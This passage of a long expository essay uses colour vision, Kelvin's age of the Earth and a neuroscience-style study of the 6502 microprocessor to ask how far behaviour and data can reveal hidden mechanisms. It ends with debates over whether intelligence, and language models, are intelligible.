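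A different experiment shows how such an assumption can mislead. Around 1940 the British physicist W. S. Stiles measured the faintest flash of one colour that people could see against a background of another. Mollon (1982) explains in *Color Vision* that if only one kind of receptor detects the flash, the background's colour should matter only by changing how much of its light that receptor absorbs. So if one background must be a hundred times as bright as another to hide the same flash, the receptor is a hundredth as sensitive to the first background's wavelength as to the second's. Stiles found three main mechanisms, with sensitivities quite close to those of the real receptors. But his results did not fit three mechanisms perfectly, and he eventually proposed three different ones for blue light alone. By 1982 most researchers blamed his assumption that light absorbed by one mechanism never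 affects the sensitivity of another. Stiles's data were sound, but without Maxwell's matches they would have suggested too many receptors.

### Single cones and genes

The retina's receptors for daylight are cells called cones. As late as 1872, in an English translation of his lectures, Helmholtz admitted that no anatomical fact about humans or other mammals supported the three-receptor theory. Hurvich and Jameson pointed out that people would see the same colours whether three light-absorbing pigments sat in three kinds of cell or some cells contained two or more pigments. Behaviour therefore couldn't show how the pigments were arranged, and somebody had to examine the cells to find out.

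In 1964 two teams, one at Johns Hopkins and one at Harvard, passed tiny beams of light through single cones and measured which wavelengths each cone absorbed. The cones fell into three groups. These measurements were rough, and Mollon dates reliable ones for human cones to about 1980. Curves he reproduces from 137 receptors in seven human retinas show that the three cone pigments absorb best at about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. The last is in the yellow-green part of the spectrum, so the cone that scientists used to call "red" is not most sensitive to red light. Young and Maxwell were right about the number of receptors, and Maxwell was right that their sensitivities overlap, but neither had identified the colours each receptor responds to best.

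In 1986 Jeremy Nathans and his colleagues at Stanford described the genes for the three cone pigments. The genes for the L and M pigments are almost identical and lie next to each other on the X chromosome. Men have only one X chromosome, so red-green colour blindness is much more common among them. Many of the colour-blind men the team studied lacked one of these genes or had a hybrid of the two, so König's assumption was true of some colour-blind people but not all.

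In 1931 an international commission adopted standard matching curves, which manufacturers used for decades before anyone had measured a human cone. Phone screens still produce yellow by shining red and green light. Wandell and colleagues remark that Maxwell's curves would have been useful for colour photography even if he had been wrong about the receptors. The curves describe which mixtures of light look alike, which is all a photographer needs, but a doctor who wants to know how a retinal disease will affect colour vision needs to understand the mechanism.

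### Hering's opposed colours

Ewald Hering, a German physiologist, developed a rival theory in the 1870s. He started from how colours look rather than which lights match. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but nobody sees a reddish green or a yellowish blue. Yellow doesn't look like a mixture, although red and green light can produce it. Hering concluded that vision depends on three pairs of opposites: red and green, yellow and blue, and white and black. His theory also explained why colour-blind people tend to lose colours in pairs.

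Hurvich and Jameson measured these opposites. To find out how yellow a yellowish-green light looks, they added blue light until the observer said the mixture looked neither yellow nor blue. The remaining colour was green, and the amount of blue added measured the yellowness it had cancelled. They repeated this along the whole spectrum with two observers, and used red and green lights to cancel each other in the same way.

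They then combined the two theories. Three pigments absorb the light, and later nerve processes compare how much each has absorbed. In the example, one such process might compute L − M, which is +30 for the red beam and −20 for the green beam. If the other two processes also compute suitable sums or differences, the three outputs are another invertible linear transformation of L, M and S. Both theories therefore allow exactly the same matches, so matching experiments could never have decided between Hering and Helmholtz.

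A single cone is colour-blind because its signal depends only on how much light it absorbs. A dim light that it absorbs well can have the same effect as a bright light that it absorbs badly. To distinguish colours, the visual system therefore has to compare signals from different kinds of cone. Physiologists have since found cells in the retina that do this. Signals from one or two kinds of cone excite these cells, and signals from the rest inhibit them.

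It is only roughly true that Helmholtz was right about the cones and Hering about the next stage. If an L − M process alone determined how red or green a light looks, all lights that look neither reddish nor greenish should produce the same ratio of L to M. Mollon reports that the ratio clearly differs between pure yellow, at about 575 nanometres, and pure blue, at about 470. Hering was right that the visual system compares opposing signals, but the comparisons in the retina do not match his four basic colours, and researchers still disagree about how the brain gets from those comparisons to the four colours.

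### Is thinking too different from seeing?

An obvious objection is that judging whether two lights match is far simpler than forming a thought. Maxwell could describe his lights completely in physical terms, and when he added two lights, their effects on the receptors also added. His observers only had to say whether they saw a difference, and their answers hardly depended on what else they knew. None of this is true of reasoning. Nobody knows what it would mean to match an argument by mixing three others, and how people judge an argument depends on much of what they have learned.

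Some of the methods carry over to more complicated abilities. Mollon compares isolating one kind of cone with a problem in the study of memory. When people repeat a list of words a few seconds after hearing it, some of the words come from short-term memory and some from long-term memory, so the test doesn't measure either one alone. Psychologists have made progress as König did, by studying people who lack something. Some patients with severe amnesia can repeat a phone number straight away but have no memory of it a few minutes later. This is good evidence that the two kinds of memory are at least partly separate, and we can see that without knowing how the brain stores a number.

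The history of colour vision therefore shows that researchers can test a hypothesis about a hidden process in people before knowing how the process works, as Maxwell and König did. It gives much less reason to expect that behaviour will reveal how thoughts are formed. Even though lights combine in a simple, additive way and observers largely agree, ordinary colour matches left six numbers undetermined and could not show which cells held the pigments. Reasoning draws on far more of the brain, so many more mechanisms are likely to fit what people say and do.

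## Kelvin's age of the Earth: a precise answer from an incomplete model

Carnot and Maxwell reached correct conclusions from incomplete models, but Thomson (Lord Kelvin) got the age of the Earth wrong. In 1862 he estimated that the Earth had solidified about 100 million years ago, and by 1897 he thought it was probably nearer 20 million. Geologists now put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin's arithmetic was correct, but he had assumed that heat travels through the Earth only by conduction, spreading through rock that does not move.

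Kelvin was arguing against geologists who followed Charles Lyell in explaining the landscape by slow processes, acting at about their present rate over unlimited time. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he objected that the ground gets hotter with depth, so heat must be flowing out, and the Earth cannot have stayed the same forever. Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions supplied the heat, and that electric currents produced by this heat then reversed the reactions. Kelvin compared this to a clock that winds itself, and he was right that such a cycle would be perpetual motion.

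### Calculating an age from a temperature gradient

Kelvin imagined the Earth as a solid ball that was once equally hot all the way through, until its surface suddenly cooled and stayed cool. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to moving a turkey from an oven at 180 °C to a perfect freezer at −20 °C. The cold reaches about 1 centimetre into the meat after 5 minutes and about 2 centimetres after 20 minutes, because going twice as deep takes four times as long. The temperature therefore rises by about 20 degrees per millimetre of depth after 5 minutes, but by only about 10 after 20 minutes. Someone who measured 5 degrees per millimetre could work out that the turkey had been in the freezer for about 80 minutes.

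The mathematics came from Joseph Fourier's 1822 book on heat. If T is the temperature at depth x and time t, measured from the temperature of the surface, then

∂T/∂t = k × ∂²T/∂x².

A layer of rock cools when more heat leaves it at the top than enters it from below. The thermal diffusivity k measures how quickly temperature differences even out in a material. For a body that starts at temperature T0 and has its surface at zero from then on, the solution is

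T = T0 × erf(x / (2√(kt))).

The error function, erf, rises from 0 at the surface and levels off at 1 deep down. Its initial slope is 2/√π, so the temperature gradient near the surface is

G = T0 / √(πkt).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the age:

t = T0² / (πkG²).

This formula strictly applies only to a flat surface with endless rock beneath it. Kelvin could use it for a sphere because, by his calculation, even a billion years of cooling would have had no noticeable effect below a depth of 568 miles.

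Kelvin took T0 to be 7,000 °F (about 3,900 °C), a high estimate of the temperature at which rock melts. Measurements on rocks near Edinburgh gave a k of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. For G he used the commonly accepted average of 1 °F per 50 feet of depth, or about 0.0365 °C per metre. Dividing T0 by G gives about 107,000 metres. The square of that, divided by πk, is about 3.03 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 96 million years.

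### From 400 million years down to 20 million

Kelvin knew that his numbers were uncertain. Observers had reported gradients from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree Fahrenheit per foot. Because the age depends on the square of the gradient, these extremes alone would give ages from about 9 million to 460 million years. He also admitted that "we are very ignorant" of how great heat changes the properties of rock. In the 1862 paper he therefore gave a range of 20 million to 400 million years.

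Kelvin later narrowed his estimate. In his 1897 lecture *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life*, he explained that he had chosen a high melting temperature because he was anxious not to underestimate the Earth's age. Carl Barus had since found that a typical basalt is thoroughly liquid at about 1,200 °C. Using this temperature in the formula instead of 3,900 °C reduces the age to a little under 10 million years. The American geologist Clarence King accounted for pressure raising the melting point and arrived at 24 million years. Kelvin's own, more detailed calculation gave a result close to King's, and he concluded that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 40 million years ago, and "probably much nearer 20 than 40".

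Although Barus's measurements were an improvement, they moved the estimate from about 47 times too low to nearly 190 times too low. No reasonable correction to the numbers could have fixed the model. According to American Scientist, Kelvin's method gives only 24 million to 96 million years even with the best modern values. To get 4.5 billion years from the formula by changing only the starting temperature, we would need an Earth that began at nearly 27,000 °C. To get it by changing only the temperature gradient, we would need about 5 °C per kilometre, when the lowest figure Kelvin quoted was about 17.

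### Perry's objection

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the real problem. *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (Burchfield, 1975) recounts that as late as 1890 Perry thought the calculation perfectly sound. He looked at it again only after Lord Salisbury, a leading politician, used Kelvin's results in a speech to discredit the evidence of geologists and biologists. Perry tried to persuade Kelvin in private, and in January 1895 he published his criticism in *Nature*. He thought it hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's mathematics, so he examined the assumptions.

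In Kelvin's model, nearly all the heat that escapes comes from the outermost hundred kilometres or so. As this layer cools, the temperature gradient at the surface falls, while the enormous store of heat further down stays where it is. Perry realised that if heat moved more easily in the interior, the deep rock would keep heating the outer layer, and the gradient could stay high for far longer. This would happen if the interior were fluid beneath a thin solid shell, because hot material would rise and cooler material would sink (convection).

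We can see the size of the effect by using Kelvin's numbers for an Earth with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly mixed interior. With today's gradient, the bottom of the lid must be about 1,825 °C hotter than the surface. If the interior started at 3,900 °C, it has lost a little over half its heat. It loses heat in proportion to its temperature, so the time taken is

t = (L × R / 3k) × ln(T0 / T1),

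where L is the thickness of the lid, R is the Earth's radius and T1 is the interior's present temperature. (R/3 is the volume of the Earth divided by its surface area, so it measures how much hot rock lies behind each square metre of surface.) If all the rock stores heat equally well, the answer is about 2.1 billion years. American Scientist reports that Perry's own calculation allowed any age up to 2 or 3 billion. He also considered a solid interior that conducts heat ten times as well as the crust, and Burchfield notes that this multiplied Kelvin's estimate by 56.

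So the same gradient fits both an Earth 96 million years old and one more than twenty times older. This is another case of underdetermination, and measuring the gradient more accurately could not have removed it. The model's fit to the gradient was also not a successful prediction, because Kelvin had used the gradient to calculate the age.

Kelvin conceded to Perry that underground heat alone might allow an age of 4,000 million years rather than 400 million, but he insisted that the Sun could not have been shining for more than a few tens of millions of years. He then attacked one version of Perry's proposal, that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. His public reply, in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, cites experiments by Robert Weber in which heating made practically no difference to the conductivity of basalt and marble, and reduced that of rock salt,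 anhydrite and quartz. Kelvin also pointed out that Perry had exaggerated the effect in his first article, and Perry published a correction. Both criticisms were fair, but neither applied to convection.

Kelvin had reasons for thinking that the interior was solid. Experiments showed that molten granite shrinks by about a fifth when it freezes, so he argued that any early crust would have cracked and sunk until the whole Earth was solid. He had also concluded that the Earth as a whole is more rigid than a ball of glass, and the study of tides supported him. Perry replied that rock could be rigid from one tide to the next and still flow over a billion years. He reminded Kelvin of one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which corks floated on water under a layer of cobbler's wax, and bullets rested on top. The wax seemed solid, but within a year the bullets had sunk through it and the corks had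 risen to the top. Geologists now partly agree with both men. The mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, is almost entirely solid rock that seems rigid over short periods but flows fast enough to carry heat.

### Why radioactivity was not the main error

Most accounts blame Kelvin's mistake on radioactivity, which nobody knew about in 1862. Burchfield, for example, writes that its discovery destroyed the basis of Kelvin's calculations. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat. The physicist Ernest Rutherford lectured on the subject the next year with Kelvin in the audience. Rutherford liked to recall pleasing him by saying that Kelvin's limit on the Earth's age had always depended on nobody finding a new source of heat.

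England, Molnar and Richter (2007), in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, argue that this story is wrong because adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation barely changes the result. Radioactive decay produces about half of the heat that now leaves the Earth, but most of it arises deep in a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. Kelvin's model moved heat only by conduction, so heat produced deeper down would stay trapped. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, likewise says that Kelvin's main error was to ignore every other way heat can leave the Earth.

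Radioactive dating did show that Kelvin's answer was wrong. Radioactive elements decay at known rates, so geologists can date a rock by measuring how much of them has decayed, and the oldest rocks are billions of years old. But these dates do not explain why his calculation failed. Blaming the missing heat source may have held geology back, because it drew attention away from the flowing interior. An American Scientist article argues that if scientists had absorbed Perry's point, opponents of continental drift would have struggled to maintain that continents cannot move.

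### What could have warned Kelvin

An engineer could test Carnot's limit by building an engine, but in 1862 nobody could measure the age of the Earth directly. Kelvin needed another way to find out whether his model's estimate was wrong.

Kelvin could have tested how far his answer depended on assumptions that nobody had checked. He had done this for the temperature and the gradient, but not for the way heat travels. In his 1862 paper he stated that currents in a fluid move heat far more effectively than conduction does, and he discussed the common belief in a thin crust over a liquid interior before rejecting it. Calculating the age under that belief would have shown him how much his answer depended on rejecting it. The geologist Thomas Mellard Reade tried something similar in 1878 and, according to Burchfield, found that small changes in Kelvin's assumed conditions could give ages as different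 as 25 million and 1.6 billion years.

Kelvin's collaborator Peter Guthrie Tait saw no point in such exercises. He told Perry that nobody had any data on the deep interior, so Perry's assumptions were no better supported than Kelvin's. That would have been a good answer if Perry had claimed that the Earth was 2 billion years old, but he claimed only that it might be. Kelvin had announced a maximum age, so one credible model that allowed an older Earth was enough to undermine his claim. Perry's letter would not have undermined the more modest claim that, if the Earth's interior conducts heat like the rocks at the surface, the Earth is about 100 million years old.

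The same check applies to any hypothesis built on an incomplete model. We should look for assumptions that nobody has tested, replace each with an alternative that the evidence still allows, and calculate again. If the answer changes a lot, the hypothesis is only as reliable as that assumption, however precise its numbers look.

Kelvin could also have paid more attention to evidence from geology and biology, although in the 1860s it was too imprecise to refute an estimate of 100 million years. Charles Darwin had suggested in 1859 that erosion took 300 million years to shape the Weald, a region of southern England. Two geologists disputed this figure. John Phillips thought that erosion was more than a hundred times faster, and Joseph Beete Jukes thought Darwin's figure might be a hundred times too high or a hundred times too low. Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin in 1867 that he would accept 10 billion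 years of geological history, which is more than twice the Earth's real age.

It was a better reason to doubt 20 million years. The geologist Archibald Geikie had been among the first to accept Kelvin's 100 million years, but in 1892 he protested that the physicists' latest figures left too little time for the rocks to form. He was sure their argument contained a flaw, though he did not "pretend to be able to say where it is to be found". In 1896 the zoologist Edward Poulton argued that evolution needed even more time than geologists were asking for. There was also evidence against the assumption of a rigid interior. Many geologists already believed that mountain ranges float on the denser rock beneath them, as icebergs float on water, and this requires the rock below to give way over long periods.

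Evidence can check a hypothesis only if it does not depend on that hypothesis. Several geologists calculated ages of about 100 million years from the thickness of sediments, which looked like confirmation of Kelvin's estimate, but Burchfield finds that Kelvin's results had influenced virtually all of these calculations. When independent lines of evidence conflict, both sides have reason to re-examine their assumptions, even though the conflict doesn't show which side is wrong. The same applies to people who forecast by extending a trend.

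Neither check requires a complete theory. Perry knew nothing about radioactivity or the movement of continents, and his model was also a crude simplification, but it allowed an age of the right order of magnitude. Kelvin's formula is still useful for studying the ocean floor, which forms hot at volcanic ridges and cools as it moves away. According to American Scientist, his simple solution explains the depth of most of the floor. It fails for floor older than 80 or 90 million years, and geophysicists have used that failure to learn about convection underneath.

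Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age shows the limits of testing a result by varying its assumptions. He estimated that gravity, by pulling the Sun's matter together, had released enough energy to keep it shining at its present rate for at most 100 million years. King thought the rough agreement between the estimated ages of the Sun and the Earth put the burden of proof on the geologists. Both estimates were far too low, for different reasons. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which no physicist in 1862 could have included as an alternative, so the only available evidence of the error was rocks and fossils that seemed to have taken longer to form.

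## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Kelvin had to guess how heat moved inside the Earth because he could not look there. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) describe a popular belief among neuroscientists that they mainly lack data. If that is right, people who want good hypotheses about thinking might have to wait until neuroscientists can map every connection in the brain and record every cell. Nobody can test the belief on a brain, because nobody knows what the right account of a brain would be. But engineers know exactly how a computer chip works, so Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to one and checked the results.

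The chip was the MOS 6502, which dates from 1975. Nearly identical versions ran the Apple I computer and the Atari games console. Greg James and others in the Visual6502 project had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. Since engineers know how a transistor responds to its inputs, the project could simulate the chip and report whether each transistor was on or off at every moment.

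The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The part that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Anyone who understood the chip could give a description like this. In Marr's terms, Jonas and Kording knew the physical parts completely and wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would reveal the procedure.

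### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain region does by studying people or animals with damage to that region, called a lesion. (The equivalent in machine learning is ablation.) Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

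Fixing any one of 1,565 transistors in one state made no difference, while fixing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each needed for two games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the chip.) A neuroscientist with only these results might conclude that one of the 186 was specialized for Donkey Kong.

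The finding that only Donkey Kong needs that transistor would be true of the three games, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" because no transistor on the chip specialises in a game. Transistors help with simple operations such as addition, which any program might use. If a fault stopped the chip from carrying a 1 to the next column when it adds, it would still get 7 for 5 + 2, because adding 101 and 010 in binary involves no carrying. But it would get 6 instead of 8 for 5 + 3, because adding 101 and 011 requires carrying. Only Donkey Kong would fail if it happened to be the only game that needed a sum with carrying before its first frame.

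Some transistors are listed as needed only by Donkey Kong because, of the three games tested, it was the only one that used them while starting up. This doesn't show what the transistors are for, and it would be a poor reason to hypothesize that a fourth game wouldn't need them. Testing more games could never add to the list, and would probably shorten it.

### Results that looked like a brain's

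Jonas and Kording also counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. These transistors had no direct connection with brightness, though neuroscientists who find a cell that responds this way often infer that it helps to represent brightness. When they averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, Jonas and Kording found rhythms that looked much like brain waves. These were by-products of the chip's activity and explained almost nothing about how it computes.

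Some results were partly right. In one method, researchers infer that one region influences another if the first region's past activity helps to predict the second's. This method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. One pattern matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, but neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

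Complete knowledge of the parts was enough to predict exactly what the chip would do, even after damage, because anyone could run the simulation. But running the simulation doesn't show that the chip contains an adder, or where to find it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, a 2021 paper inspired partly by the chip study, proposes that reverse-engineering a circuit means summarising its computation both faithfully and concisely. The simulation is faithful, but it produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, whereas an engineer can explain in a few sentences how the chip fetches and decodes instructions and adds numbers.

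### Is a chip too different from a brain?

The study divided neuroscientists even before publication. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented it at a workshop, some people said they'd thought of the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains evolved, change their connections whenever they learn, and contain many spare circuits that can take over when others fail.

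Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips are very different, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also behaves identically every time, and researchers can record or alter any part of it. Spare circuits don't support Sejnowski's case either, because they make lesions harder to interpret. If two circuits can do the same job, damaging either one alone has no effect, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters.

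Sejnowski objects, more convincingly, that in the brain "the software is the hardware". Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which are stored in memory outside the chip, so nobody could have found the difference by studying transistors. A person's skills depend on connections in the brain itself, so it is more reasonable to look there for parts that specialise in one skill. This weakens the analogy with the Donkey Kong transistor, but it doesn't explain why the other methods failed to reveal the registers and the adder. Another difference favours the chip, which people designed as modules built from smaller modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that we don't know whether the brain is structured this way.

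Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, repeated the lesion experiment on a small neural network that nobody had designed by hand. They used an algorithm that imitates evolution to produce the network, which plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. When they silenced its neurons one at a time, neuron 0 seemed to contribute almost nothing. But when they cut individual connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage.

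To resolve this, they also removed neurons in many different combinations and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average amount by which removing it lowers the score, taken over all possible orders of removing the parts. Suppose either of two parts is enough for a score of 100, and the score is 0 with neither. Removing the first part then has no effect, while removing the second lowers the score by 100. Each part is second in half of the orders, so each has a value of 50. Removing only one part at a time would have given each a value of 0.

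By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. The method therefore works despite spare circuits, but the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of parts. For a chip with 3,510 transistors, the number of possible combinations has more than a thousand digits, so researchers can only try a sample. A Shapley value also measures only how much a part matters, not what it does. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's connections separately to find that its play depended heavily on two neurons that inhibited themselves and each other.

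### Starting with a hypothesis

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues agree that the methods failed on the chip but blame the way neuroscientists use them. The "behaviour" in the study was ten seconds of activity with nobody playing, and Jonas and Kording were not testing any hypothesis about it. Krakauer and colleagues think a recording of a full game would have been no more useful, because it would contain endless patterns and no indication of which ones mattered. They suggest that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the game responds to the joystick and keeps score, and only then ask how the chip does this.

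They give the example of barn owls, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could use this delay. Suppose the sound arrives 100 millionths of a second earlier at the left ear, and a cell receives the left ear's signal along a path that takes 100 millionths of a second longer. Both signals then reach the cell at the same moment. If each cell fires only when its two signals arrive together, and different cells have different delays, then the cell that fires shows where the sound came from.

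Biologists later looked for these delays and detectors in barn owls and largely confirmed the proposal. They also found that gerbils solve the same problem by a different procedure, so the hypothesis could have been wrong about owls too. Jeffress arrived at his hypothesis by thinking about the task, years before anyone had traced the circuit. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that even extensive recording and anatomy would have led anyone to this explanation without a hypothesis to test.

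Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They write that better theories would have helped, because if they had known the chip contains adders, they could have searched for them. A researcher who had never seen inside a chip could have guessed that it has adders, because a machine that keeps score must add. The next step would be to make the chip repeat one sum and find out which transistors that sum needs. They say their lesions would have been more informative if they had isolated a single operation like this. They used whole games partly because nobody can make a brain do only one thing.

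A hypothesis can be useful here even if it is wrong. *Remembrance of things perceived* (2023) argues that without some theory of the steps involved, lesion studies lead to circular explanations, such as that the cerebellum does whatever people can't do without it. Similarly, if all we know about the Donkey Kong transistor is that the game fails without it, we can say only that it does something the game needs.

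### The roundworm's wiring diagram

In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists also know the worm's genome and cell types. Even so, Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that our understanding of how all this produces the worm's behaviour "remains frustratingly incomplete".

Krakauer held much the same view in an April 2026 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*. When the host suggested that nobody can reliably predict the worm's behaviour from the map, Krakauer replied that the map is valuable as a library. A biologist who suspects that a neuron triggers a movement can look up which cells it connects to and work out which ones to test next. He doubts that studying the map alone will produce many hypotheses, though he acknowledges that some colleagues disagree.

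The worm is a weaker example than the chip because a wiring diagram doesn't fully describe the parts. Jonas and Kording point out that such maps leave out how each neuron responds to its inputs, including which chemicals carry its signals. The chip's diagram was enough for a perfect simulation only because engineers already knew how every transistor behaves. Better knowledge of the worm's neurons might therefore improve predictions a great deal, but the chip study suggests that biologists would still need ideas about what the circuits do.

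### The level between neurons and everyday psychology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a gap in our knowledge of the brain in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They observe that science can tell us a lot about individual neurons, and that we can all explain ordinary behaviour, for example by saying that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice. But they say we know very little about the procedures by which neurons produce that behaviour.

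Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can discover this middle level. They compare it to the differential in a car, the set of gears that lets the wheels turn at different speeds. Someone who understands the gears can predict what they will do without simulating every atom, and also knows when the prediction will fail, such as when the teeth wear down. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that minds must have some such structure, because your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can. They also mention people with amnesia who repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, which suggests that a stable process produces it. And brains that evolved when people were making stone axes can design nuclear reactors, so it is unlikely that every task depends on a separate principle.

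They add that scientists have often been wrong to call something beyond explanation. One of their examples is Kelvin, who in 1903 still believed that living things depend on a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry.

These arguments are good evidence that human thought has regularities, but weaker evidence that anyone will find a short description of the mechanism. A mother's predictions come from long acquaintance, and she may have no idea how her child's mind works. The chip also starts each game the same way, but this did not help Jonas and Kording find the adder. Krakauer is more doubtful than Yudkowsky and Soares. In the 2026 interview he said that a diagram of nerve cells can explain why a knee jerks when a doctor taps it, but he couldn't imagine one that would explain how somebody understands the word "justice". That counts against explanations in terms of neurons, but an explanation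 in terms of procedures might still be possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident about language models. They think a model might have no short, complete description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread over a thousand places. A transformer's developers are in much the same position as Jonas and Kording with the chip. They can read every weight, record every intermediate number, switch off any part and run the model again. But the weights have no labels showing what each part does. Researchers have traced the steps behind a few abilities, but they have no engineer's diagram to check their answers against.

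Researchers can still test an explanation by using it to make new predictions. Suppose that switching off one part of a model ruins its answers to a set of questions in French but not to a set in German. The part might handle French, or something that only the French questions happened to require, such as dates. If it handles French, switching it off should also ruin answers to French questions without dates but not answers to German questions about dates.

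## Language models built and forecast without a theory of intelligence

Developers built language models without a detailed account of how intelligence works. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people who do this have no right to expect success. His *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, from the same year, opens with a conversation with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky replies that if you don't know how your AI works, "that is not good. It is bad." He reasons that ignorance is a fact about the builder's state of mind, so it can't be what makes a network work.

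He then listed five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence: buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it, wait for the internet to become complex enough to think, type in a huge number of common-sense facts, copy a scanned brain part by part, or rerun evolution on a vast computer. Yudkowsky accepted that copying a brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon, but he did not concede this about neural networks. He compared their supporters to alchemists, as Rahimi later would, and wrote that a builder of flying machines needs a concept of lift, not just the knowledge that birds somehow fly.

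By contrast, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, says that progress so far "hasn't required much understanding of intelligence". Developers rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights described earlier, which they can use without knowing what intelligence is. Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is evolution, which also counted against Deutsch's argument. Yudkowsky had already granted the point about evolution in 2008, so it is mainly the verdict on neural networks that has changed.

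The 2008 essay makes a separate claim about safety. Yudkowsky told the man that even if someone built an AI without understanding it, they could not predict that it would do anything good. The success of language models doesn't refute this, and he and Soares still hold a similar view. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they say today's AI is more like alchemy than chemistry and warn against scaling up a system like ChatGPT to superhuman intelligence.

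### Algorithms that nobody wrote

Some readers defend the 2008 essay by pointing out that gradient descent, rather than a person, finds the algorithms inside a language model. On this view, Yudkowsky was right that people can't design an intelligence they don't understand, and developers needed enormous amounts of data and computing power to make up for what they didn't know.

This is a fair description of training, but it doesn't show that builders need to understand intelligence. The man in the conversation already praised networks for finding solutions that nobody understood, and Yudkowsky told him not to rely on that. If people can get a capable machine by setting up a search for one, they don't need to understand what the search finds. A reader called buybuydandavis had made much the same objection under MinibearRex's repost of the essay (2012), writing that machine learning "routinely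 produces algorithms that people don't understand" and that these outperform other methods.

A better defence is that Yudkowsky was attacking the bad argument that neural networks will be intelligent because they resemble the brain. The argument is as weak as he said, though its conclusion could still be true. But he also overstated how much builders need to understand. The Montgolfier brothers sent people up in a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke lifted it. Like the steam engineers, they could see whether a change had helped, and developers can do the same by measuring the prediction penalty.

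The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, had been blunter the day before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, calling it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He thought an AI would need to inherit much of what people have learned. People still disagree about whether any current model is at the human level, but raw data has taken models much further than Hanson's remark suggests. He was partly right about the inheritance, because the raw data was text in which people had written down much of what they know.

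Hanson also replied to the essay itself. He said we shouldn't count on a great insight, because some systems are just a mass of details that we have to master one by one.

### Two sets of expectations from 2010

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) call intelligence intelligible to the extent that efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics, rather than being a collection of solutions to special cases. Although they acknowledged that the unknowns were very large, they listed six things to expect if intelligence is intelligible and four to expect if it is not. The table groups these expectations by subject and compares them with events.

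| Subject | If intelligence is intelligible | If it is not | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route to human-level AI | A conceptual breakthrough, and therefore little warning | Gradual development | Mostly gradual, through larger models and more data, although the transformer was an important new idea |
| The role of neuroscience | If neuroscience leads the way, AI inspired by the brain comes before a working copy of a whole brain | Developers copy the brain's tricks instead of repeating evolution's expensive search | Neuroscience has not led the way, and training is itself an expensive search |
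| Progress past the human level | AI has a large advantage over people at designing better AI, and may improve suddenly | Gradual development | Too early to judge |
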